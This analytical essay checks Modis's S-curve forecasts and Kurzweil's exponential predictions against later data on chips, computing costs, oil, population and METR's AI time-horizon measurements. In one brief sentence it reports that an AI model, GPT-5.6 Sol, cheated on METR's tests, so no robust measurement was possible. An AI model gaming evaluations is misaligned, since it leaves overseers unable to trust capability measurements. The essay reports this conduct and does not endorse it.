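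People in the industry disagree about what to call this slowdown. Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, said in October 2026 that Moore's law had basically reached its end, according to 每日经济新闻's *英伟达黄仁勋：人工智能正在推动人类历史上规模最为庞大的基础设施建设* (2026), a Chinese news report. Wong and colleagues write that improvements in scaling, power and cost have "slowed to a crawl" despite massive research. Kevin Zhang, a senior TSMC executive, told Tom's Hardware that his engineers keep finding ways to shrink transistors without the most expensive new lithography machines. Both companies have an interest in their answers, since Nvidia sells whole systems and TSMC sells new processes. There is little disagreement, though, that transistors are still shrinking, but much more slowly than before.

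These figures also show how hard Modis's life-cycle table is to apply. If only full generations count, life cycles have lengthened from two years to three, which would place chips before the midpoint of their envelope. But TSMC now also releases a new process for phones and similar devices every year, often with gains of only a few per cent. If those count too, life cycles are short and the steps small, as Modis would expect near a ceiling.

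### Modis's transistor forecast

In 2012 Modis predicted that the number of transistors on a microprocessor would increase by at most a factor of eight. Gordon Moore had said he expected three more generations, which would give an eightfold increase if the number doubled each time, and Modis thought the slowdown would keep growth below that. His chart shows the curve reaching its ceiling by the late 2020s. The newest processor on the chart, Intel's Poulson, has 3.1 billion transistors, so his limit comes to about 25 billion.

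Manufacturers' own counts show how much the number of transistors has grown. A fair comparison must separate single chips from packages that join several chips, and general processors from AI accelerators, which have long been larger. The last column gives the growth Moore's law predicts over the same years.

| Type | 2012 | Later product | Growth | Moore's law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Processor, single chip | Intel Poulson, 3.1 billion | Apple M3 Max (2023), 92 billion | 30× | 45× |
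| Processor, package | Intel Poulson, 3.1 billion | Apple M3 Ultra (2025), 184 billion | 59× | 91× |
| Accelerator, single chip | Nvidia GK110, 7.1 billion | Half of Nvidia Blackwell (2024), 104 billion | 15× | 64× |
| Accelerator, package | Nvidia GK110, 7.1 billion | Nvidia Rubin (2026), 336 billion | 47× | 128× |

Growth has exceeded Modis's limit in every row. The Apple chips overstate the growth of processors somewhat, because they include large graphics units that Poulson lacked. The accelerators are more alike, and a single chip has grown 15-fold, closer to Modis's eightfold than to the 64-fold of Moore's law. Modis correctly predicted that growth would slow, but he underestimated how much was left. Kurzweil was also too pessimistic about this paradigm, expecting it to end by 2019.

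Packages will keep growing. The area that a lithography machine can expose at once, called a reticle, limits the size of a single chip. TSMC (2026) already makes packages 5.5 times that size and plans 14 for 2028, enough for about ten large computing chips and twenty stacks of memory. It also plans to stack A14 chips from 2029. This resembles the three-dimensional sixth paradigm that Kurzweil predicted, but so far it lowers the cost per transistor less than shrinking transistors did. A package with twice as many chips needs roughly twice as much silicon, so the extra transistors are not much cheaper than the first ones.

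### Computation per dollar

Kurzweil prefers to measure computing by speed per dollar rather than by transistors, because speed per dollar also captures better designs. In *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing*, Nordhaus (2007) estimated that computing had improved by a factor of between 1.7 trillion and 76 trillion since people calculated by hand. He also found a sharp break around the Second World War, which looks more like one very large paradigm shift than steady acceleration. In *Superexponential Long-term Trends in Information Technology*, Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2011) examined six long data series on storage, bandwidth and computing speed. They ruled out a plain exponential in all six and found the data consistent with shrinking doubling times. This supports Kurzweil's reading of the past, although they questioned whether such trends could last.

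More recent data suggest that the acceleration has reversed. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, studied 470 graphics processors released from 2006 to 2021 and found that speed per dollar doubled about every 2.5 years. Its later data on AI chips show a similar improvement of about 30% a year. The equation Kurzweil fitted to twentieth-century data gives a doubling time of about eleven months by 2023.

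In 2001, Ray Kurzweil predicted that $1,000 would buy 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations per second by 2023, enough by his estimate to match one human brain. Nvidia's RTX 4090, a graphics card from late 2022, cost $1,599, or about $940 in 2001 dollars. It performs about 6.6 × 10¹⁴ simple 8-bit operations per second, about a thirtieth of what he predicted. Closing that gap would take five more doublings, or roughly twelve years at the recent pace. At the same pace, the thirty doublings he needs between the early 2030s and 2045 would take 75 years.

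Part of the recent progress also came from calculating with shorter numbers. Epoch AI estimates that AI chips run about ten times as fast with 16-bit numbers on specialised circuits as with ordinary 32-bit numbers. Designers have since moved to 8 and 4 bits, but they can't halve the length of a number many more times, so this source of progress will run out.

Computation per dollar is still growing exponentially, doubling every 2.5 years long after Dennard scaling ended, and none of this shows that it is close to a ceiling. But Bloom, Jones and colleagues calculated in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020) that doubling the density of chips takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. Kurzweil counted on growing resources to raise the growth rate, but chipmakers needed the extra researchers just to keep it steady. The industry can't keep multiplying its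 research staff, so progress should slow further unless AI takes over enough of the research.

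## How well S-curve fits have predicted where growth stops

Kurzweil and Modis agree that growth has limits, so an S-curve counts against a singularity only if someone can say how high its ceiling is. Modis has tried to do this with a general argument about the "knee" in Kurzweil's exponential curve and by fitting logistic curves to particular trends. Enough time has passed to check many of his results.

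### The knee argument

An exponential has no knee, but Modis thinks one can still ask when growth begins to have a serious effect on society. He argues that this happens between about 10% and 13% of the S-curve's ceiling. Below that range, a process is too small to matter much, like a tree seedling that a rabbit can still eat. Above it, growth no longer looks exponential. If Kurzweil is right that technology has reached its knee, the ceiling should be roughly ten times today's level.

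Modis supported this with three cases, which he presented in 2006 and again in 2012. The table gives his estimates of how much of its ceiling each case had reached at the knee.

| Case | 2006 | 2012 |
|---|---|---|
| World population | 8% or 28% | 8% |
| US oil production | 10% | 7% |
| Transistors per chip | 3% | 12.5% |

The lowest figure in 2012 put the knee at 7% of the ceiling, which makes the ceiling at most 14 times as high as the knee. The lowest figure in 2006 was 3%, a factor of about 30, and Modis allowed for a factor of up to 100.

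The figures changed because he moved the knees. For oil, he settled on the early 1930s, when cars had replaced almost all horses. For population, he first offered either the seventeenth century or 1950, then dropped 1950. The transistor case is weaker still, because he took the ceiling from Gordon Moore's remarks that five, and later three, generations of chips remained, and chips have since passed that ceiling. The two remaining cases both depend on a knee that the analyst places by eye.

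In 2006 Modis used the argument to limit computing power. He extended Kurzweil's supercomputer trend to 6 × 10²³ operations per second in 2045 and treated that year as the knee. He concluded that computers would never reach 10²⁵, whereas Kurzweil expected 10⁵⁰ and beyond. (A factor of 100 would allow 6 × 10²⁵.) Modis assumed for this calculation that the trend would hold until 2045, though he personally doubted it. The calculation therefore limits only later growth, which makes it an argument against Kurzweil's ultimate computers but not against a singularity in 2045.

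If the knee was in 2005, where Kurzweil placed it, the argument makes a nearer-term prediction, which failed. The fastest supercomputer in late 2005, IBM's BlueGene/L, performed 2.8 × 10¹⁴ operations per second. China's Tianhe-2 was more than a hundred times as fast by 2013, and by the end of 2025 the record was more than 6,000 times the 2005 figure. The stricter limit of 2012 also failed, as Japan's Fugaku exceeded 14 times the late-2012 record in 2020.

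### Forecasts for the internet, oil, GDP and population

Modis's fits to particular trends are easier to judge. The outcomes below come from official statistics and, for population, the United Nations' 2024 projections.

| Trend | Modis's forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Internet users, US | Ceiling of 72% | Above 90% |
| Internet users, EU | Little more than 67% | Above 90% |
| Internet users elsewhere | From 18% to a ceiling of 33% in ten years | More than half by 2020, about 70% by 2025 |
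| Cumulative US oil output | Ceiling of about 215 billion barrels | About 260 billion by the end of 2025 |
| US real GDP | Growth slows progressively from 2013 | About 2.4% a year from 2012 to 2024, with no steady decline |
| World population | Ceiling of about 9 billion | 8.2 billion in 2025 and slowing, with a peak of 10.3 billion projected for the 2080s |

The internet forecast was the worst. Modis believed that internet use had nearly reached its ceiling in the countries ready for it, and he expected about a decade of slow growth before another S-curve began. But the number of users worldwide more than doubled between 2010 and 2020, as cheap smartphones brought people online who had never owned a computer. He had conceded that Africa, China and India would eventually catch up, but he didn't expect it so soon. He also attributed Europe's lower ceiling to differences in lifestyle, pointing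 out that Europeans own fewer cars and never went to the moon, but the gap in internet use has since almost disappeared.

Oil is a more worrying case for the method, because the fit was excellent. Modis did not print the ceiling for cumulative US output, but his penetration figures imply about 215 billion barrels. Annual output peaked in 1970 and had fallen by about half by 2008, much as a logistic curve for cumulative output requires. By then the curve was more than 90% complete. Then companies combined horizontal drilling with hydraulic fracturing to extract oil from shale. Annual output rose from 1.8 billion barrels in 2008 to about 5 billion in 2025, far above the 1970 peak, and the cumulative total passed the ceiling around 2015. The curve had correctly described the decline of conventional oil, but it did not predict the switch to a new method, which Kurzweil says happens when a paradigm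 runs out.

US GDP growth has slowed since the second half of the twentieth century, when it averaged more than 3% a year, so Modis was right that GDP had fallen below its old exponential. But growth did not keep slowing as he predicted. It averaged about 1.8% a year between 2000 and 2012 and was faster over the next twelve years.

Modis's population forecast has held up better. World population grew by more than 2% a year in the 1960s and now grows by less than 1%. Modis attributes the slowdown mainly to rising living standards, which give people things they would rather do than have children. His ceiling of 9 billion is probably too low, since the UN expects the world to reach that number in the late 2030s. The UN also expects population to decline after it peaks, which a logistic curve cannot show.

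Modis had an even clearer success with AIDS. From data up to 1988, he predicted that the disease's share of US deaths would level off at 2.3%, with the growth almost complete by 1994. Other forecasts at the time ranged from pessimistic to catastrophic. The share leveled off just above 2% around 1995, then fell as better drugs arrived. His energy forecast from the same year was less accurate. He reported that coal had kept a share of the market that the forecast had given to natural gas.

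### Two ceilings for one population

The 2012 chapter contains two S-curve fits to world population. The first uses data from 1900 to 2009 and levels off at between 9 and 10 billion people. The second uses data from the years 0 to 2000 at fifty-year intervals, which are too coarse to show the slowdown of the twentieth century. It reaches a ceiling of 1.75 trillion people in the year 2700, nearly 200 times the ceiling that the same method gave in the first fit.

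Modis describes the second curve as 23% complete. The world had 6 billion people in 2000, which is 23% of 26 billion but only about 0.3% of 1.75 trillion, so at least one of his figures must be wrong.

He does say that such a ceiling is very uncertain, with a margin of up to 75% either way at a confidence level of 90%. The margin comes from a 1994 Monte Carlo study by Debecker and Modis, which simulated random errors in the data many times and recorded how much the fitted ceiling moved. Yet even 75% below 1.75 trillion is about 440 billion, more than forty times the ceiling of the other fit. The margin covers only random errors around a single logistic, so it doesn't account for a badly chosen period or a new S-curve that starts later.

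Modis reconciles the two fits by suggesting that further S-curves could follow the present one. He cites a calculation by the physicist Cesare Marchetti that the Earth could support a trillion people, and adds that no niche in nature stays partly filled forever. He thereby concedes a good deal to Kurzweil, who relies on new curves following old ones.

### A sigmoid fitted to AI progress

The same dispute has arisen over AI. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, introduced a measure called the time horizon in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). A model's time horizon is the length of task at which it succeeds half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person rather than the model. To estimate it, METR times people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, runs the model on each task several times, and works out how its chance of success falls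 as tasks get longer. METR found that the horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019.

In February 2026, Ge and colleagues fitted a single logistic curve to the horizons of 15 leading models. The curve's inflection point was 6 June 2025, so on this fit growth was already slowing. Its mean squared error was 27, against 340 for METR's exponential, which corresponds to typical errors of about 5 and 18 minutes.

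That comparison heavily favours the logistic. Ge and colleagues measured errors in minutes, whereas METR had fitted its exponential to the logarithms of the horizons. A curve that is 50% off for GPT-4, which has a horizon of about 4 minutes, misses by 2 minutes and adds 4 to the sum of squares. A curve that is only 10% off for a model with a horizon of 173 minutes adds about 300. A fit in minutes therefore depends mostly on the last few models and very little on the earlier ones, which are the best evidence for exponential growth. The logistic also has an extra adjustable number, as in Modis's GDP comparison.

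Ge and colleagues acknowledge most of this. They call the comparison unfair, note that they had too little data to test the curves on models left out of the fit, and accept that continued exponential growth is plausible. They say they aimed to show how fragile such forecasts are. They also fitted a second version, in which a model's underlying ability and its trained skill at step-by-step reasoning each follow an S-curve. In that version, reasoning reaches its inflection point in June 2026, and overall progress levels off soon afterwards unless there is another breakthrough.

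The single logistic failed almost immediately. Models released shortly before and after its inflection point had horizons of 94 and 109 minutes, so its ceiling, which is twice the level at that point, must be about three and a half hours. METR had already measured nearly five hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 in December 2025, although the margin of error included the ceiling. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* added Claude Opus 4.6 on 20 February 2026, with an estimate of about 12 hours and a 95% interval from about 5 to 66 hours. METR had meanwhile changed its set of tasks, but this raised the estimates for earlier leading models by at most 55%, too little to explain the increase.

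Progress had also run ahead of METR's original exponential. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a horizon of 56 minutes in February 2025, and doubling every seven months would have brought this to about three hours a year later. METR's estimates of the doubling time, in days, show the same acceleration:

| Models released since | Old tasks | New tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 | 196 |
| 2023 | 165 | 131 |
| 2024 | 109 | 89 |

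(The new figure for 2019 reuses the old estimates for pre-2023 models.) METR cautions that the trend depends somewhat on the choice of tasks, as the difference between the columns shows.

Nonetheless, Ge and colleagues published a version at ICML 2026 under a firmer title, *Position: AI Capabilities Are Not Increasing Exponentially*, and kept the claim that the inflection point had passed.

Their second model is harder to test, because METR has too few difficult tasks. According to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, METR estimated the time horizon of an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at "at least 16 hours", with an interval from 8.5 to 55 hours, but only 5 of its 228 tasks take people that long. METR added the result in May 2026 and warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. In June it could not give a robust figure for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which had cheated on the tests.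 If time horizons did level off after mid-2026, these tasks could no longer show it.

The best later evidence uses a different measure, an index that combines many benchmarks. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) used it to examine how fast Anthropic's models were improving. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that scores since October 2025 had risen 1.9 times as fast as in the previous year and a half, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other ways of analysing the data gave between 1.1 and 2.9, and including other companies' models gave 1.4. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) adds that METR tentatively credits AI assistance with about 80% of the current acceleration and found no obvious bottleneck for the next year. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence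 that METR considered most informative, so outsiders cannot fully check the result. But even the lowest estimate shows progress speeding up when the single logistic required it to slow down.

METR did not fit a logistic because it saw no sign of a slowdown. Without one, small differences in the data produce very different ceilings, as Modis's two population fits illustrate.

### How the choice of scale decides the shape

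Whether AI progress looks exponential also depends on what one measures. In a simplified version of METR's method, the chance that a model completes a task of length t is given by

log-odds of success = a − b · log₂(t)

where a is the model's ability and b is how quickly tasks get harder as they get longer. The log-odds are zero when success and failure are equally likely, so the time horizon h is

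h = 2^(a/b)

If ability rises by the same amount every year, the horizon grows exponentially. The success rate on tasks of any fixed length, meanwhile, follows an S-curve, because it cannot exceed 100%. Suppose b is 1 and ability rises by one unit a year (shown here relative to a model with a two-hour horizon):

| Year | Ability | Time horizon | Success on two-hour tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −3 | 15 minutes | 5% |
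| 1 | −2 | 30 minutes | 12% |
| 2 | −1 | 1 hour | 27% |
| 3 | 0 | 2 hours | 50% |
| 4 | 1 | 4 hours | 73% |
| 5 | 2 | 8 hours | 88% |
| 6 | 3 | 16 hours | 95% |

The same progress is a straight line in the second column, an exponential in the third and an S-curve in the fourth, so whether it has an inflection point depends on the scale. But if ability stopped rising, the other two columns would stop rising too. A forecast that progress will stop is therefore more meaningful than a claim that it has passed its inflection point.

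Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, tested METR's assumption that a task's difficulty for AI rises steadily with the logarithm of the time it takes a human. They reanalysed METR's data on 228 tasks and 26 AI models with a curve that could bend. The curve was nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes, so tasks of those lengths are about equally hard for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier for a model than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Below 2 minutes and above 30, the relationship was close to what METR assumed.

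Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute that measured horizons have grown exponentially. Their result mainly affects models from the GPT-4 era, so it offers little support for a recent slowdown. But they see no reason why much longer tasks should follow the same relationship, and the data on long tasks are already thin. METR had timed people on only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more and relied on estimates for the rest. A future bend in the curve might therefore come from the tasks rather than from a slowdown in AI progress.

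### Who has to explain what

In May 2026, Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, used the failure of the AI sigmoid to make a general reply to the S-curve objection. In *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, he accepts that every exponential must end but objects to using this as a reason to expect an end soon. UN demographers repeatedly predicted too early that falling birth rates would level off, and energy forecasters made the same mistake about the growth of solar power. Alexander thinks that anyone who expects AI to stop short of some worrying level should say what will stop it and when, using a model of things like data centre construction and better algorithms. He thinks that people without such a model should use a default rule.

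Alexander's demand is reasonable, because the claim that all exponentials end fits any end date. Modis did better by giving ceilings, dates and sometimes causes, so his forecasts could be checked, and many failed. But Alexander's examples are selective. Forecasters have also predicted growth that never came, such as a catastrophic AIDS epidemic in the United States, and three hand-picked failures can't show which mistake is more common.

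The default rule, known as Lindy's law, is that a trend will probably last about as long again as it has lasted already. If it is t years old, the chance that it ends within the next s years is

s / (t + s)

Alexander dates the current era of AI progress from 2019. A seven-year-old trend has an even chance of lasting another seven years and a 22% (2/9) chance of ending within two years.

The rule has a mixed record on trends in computing. In 1995, according to Modis, Moore expected five more generations of chips, or about ten years. Moore's law was then thirty years old, so the rule would have predicted another thirty years, until 2025. Chipmakers roughly kept up the two-year pace until about 2020, so the rule came much closer than Moore did. It did less well on Dennard scaling, which lasted from about 1974 to 2005. In 1990 the rule would have predicted an end in 2006, which was almost exactly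 right, but in 2004 it would have predicted another thirty years. For every trend that ends, the rule predicts too short a time in the first half of the trend's life and too long a time in the second. It works on average for someone who comes across a trend at a random moment, but people are asking about AI now because it is advancing unusually fast, so this is not a random moment.

The estimate also depends on which trend one counts. If the faster growth in time horizons since 2024 is a separate trend, it is only about two years old, and its chance of ending within two years is 50% instead of 22%. The rule covers any change in a trend's shape, including a change to faster growth, which METR's assessment of Anthropic suggests has happened.

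The same test applies to Kurzweil's forecast of a singularity in 2045. The AI trend that began in 2019 would have to last another 19 years to reach that date, and the rule gives it a 27% chance of doing so. The growth of computing power per dollar, which he charts from 1939, would have about an 82% chance, but its doubling time has changed so much that it may not count as a single trend.
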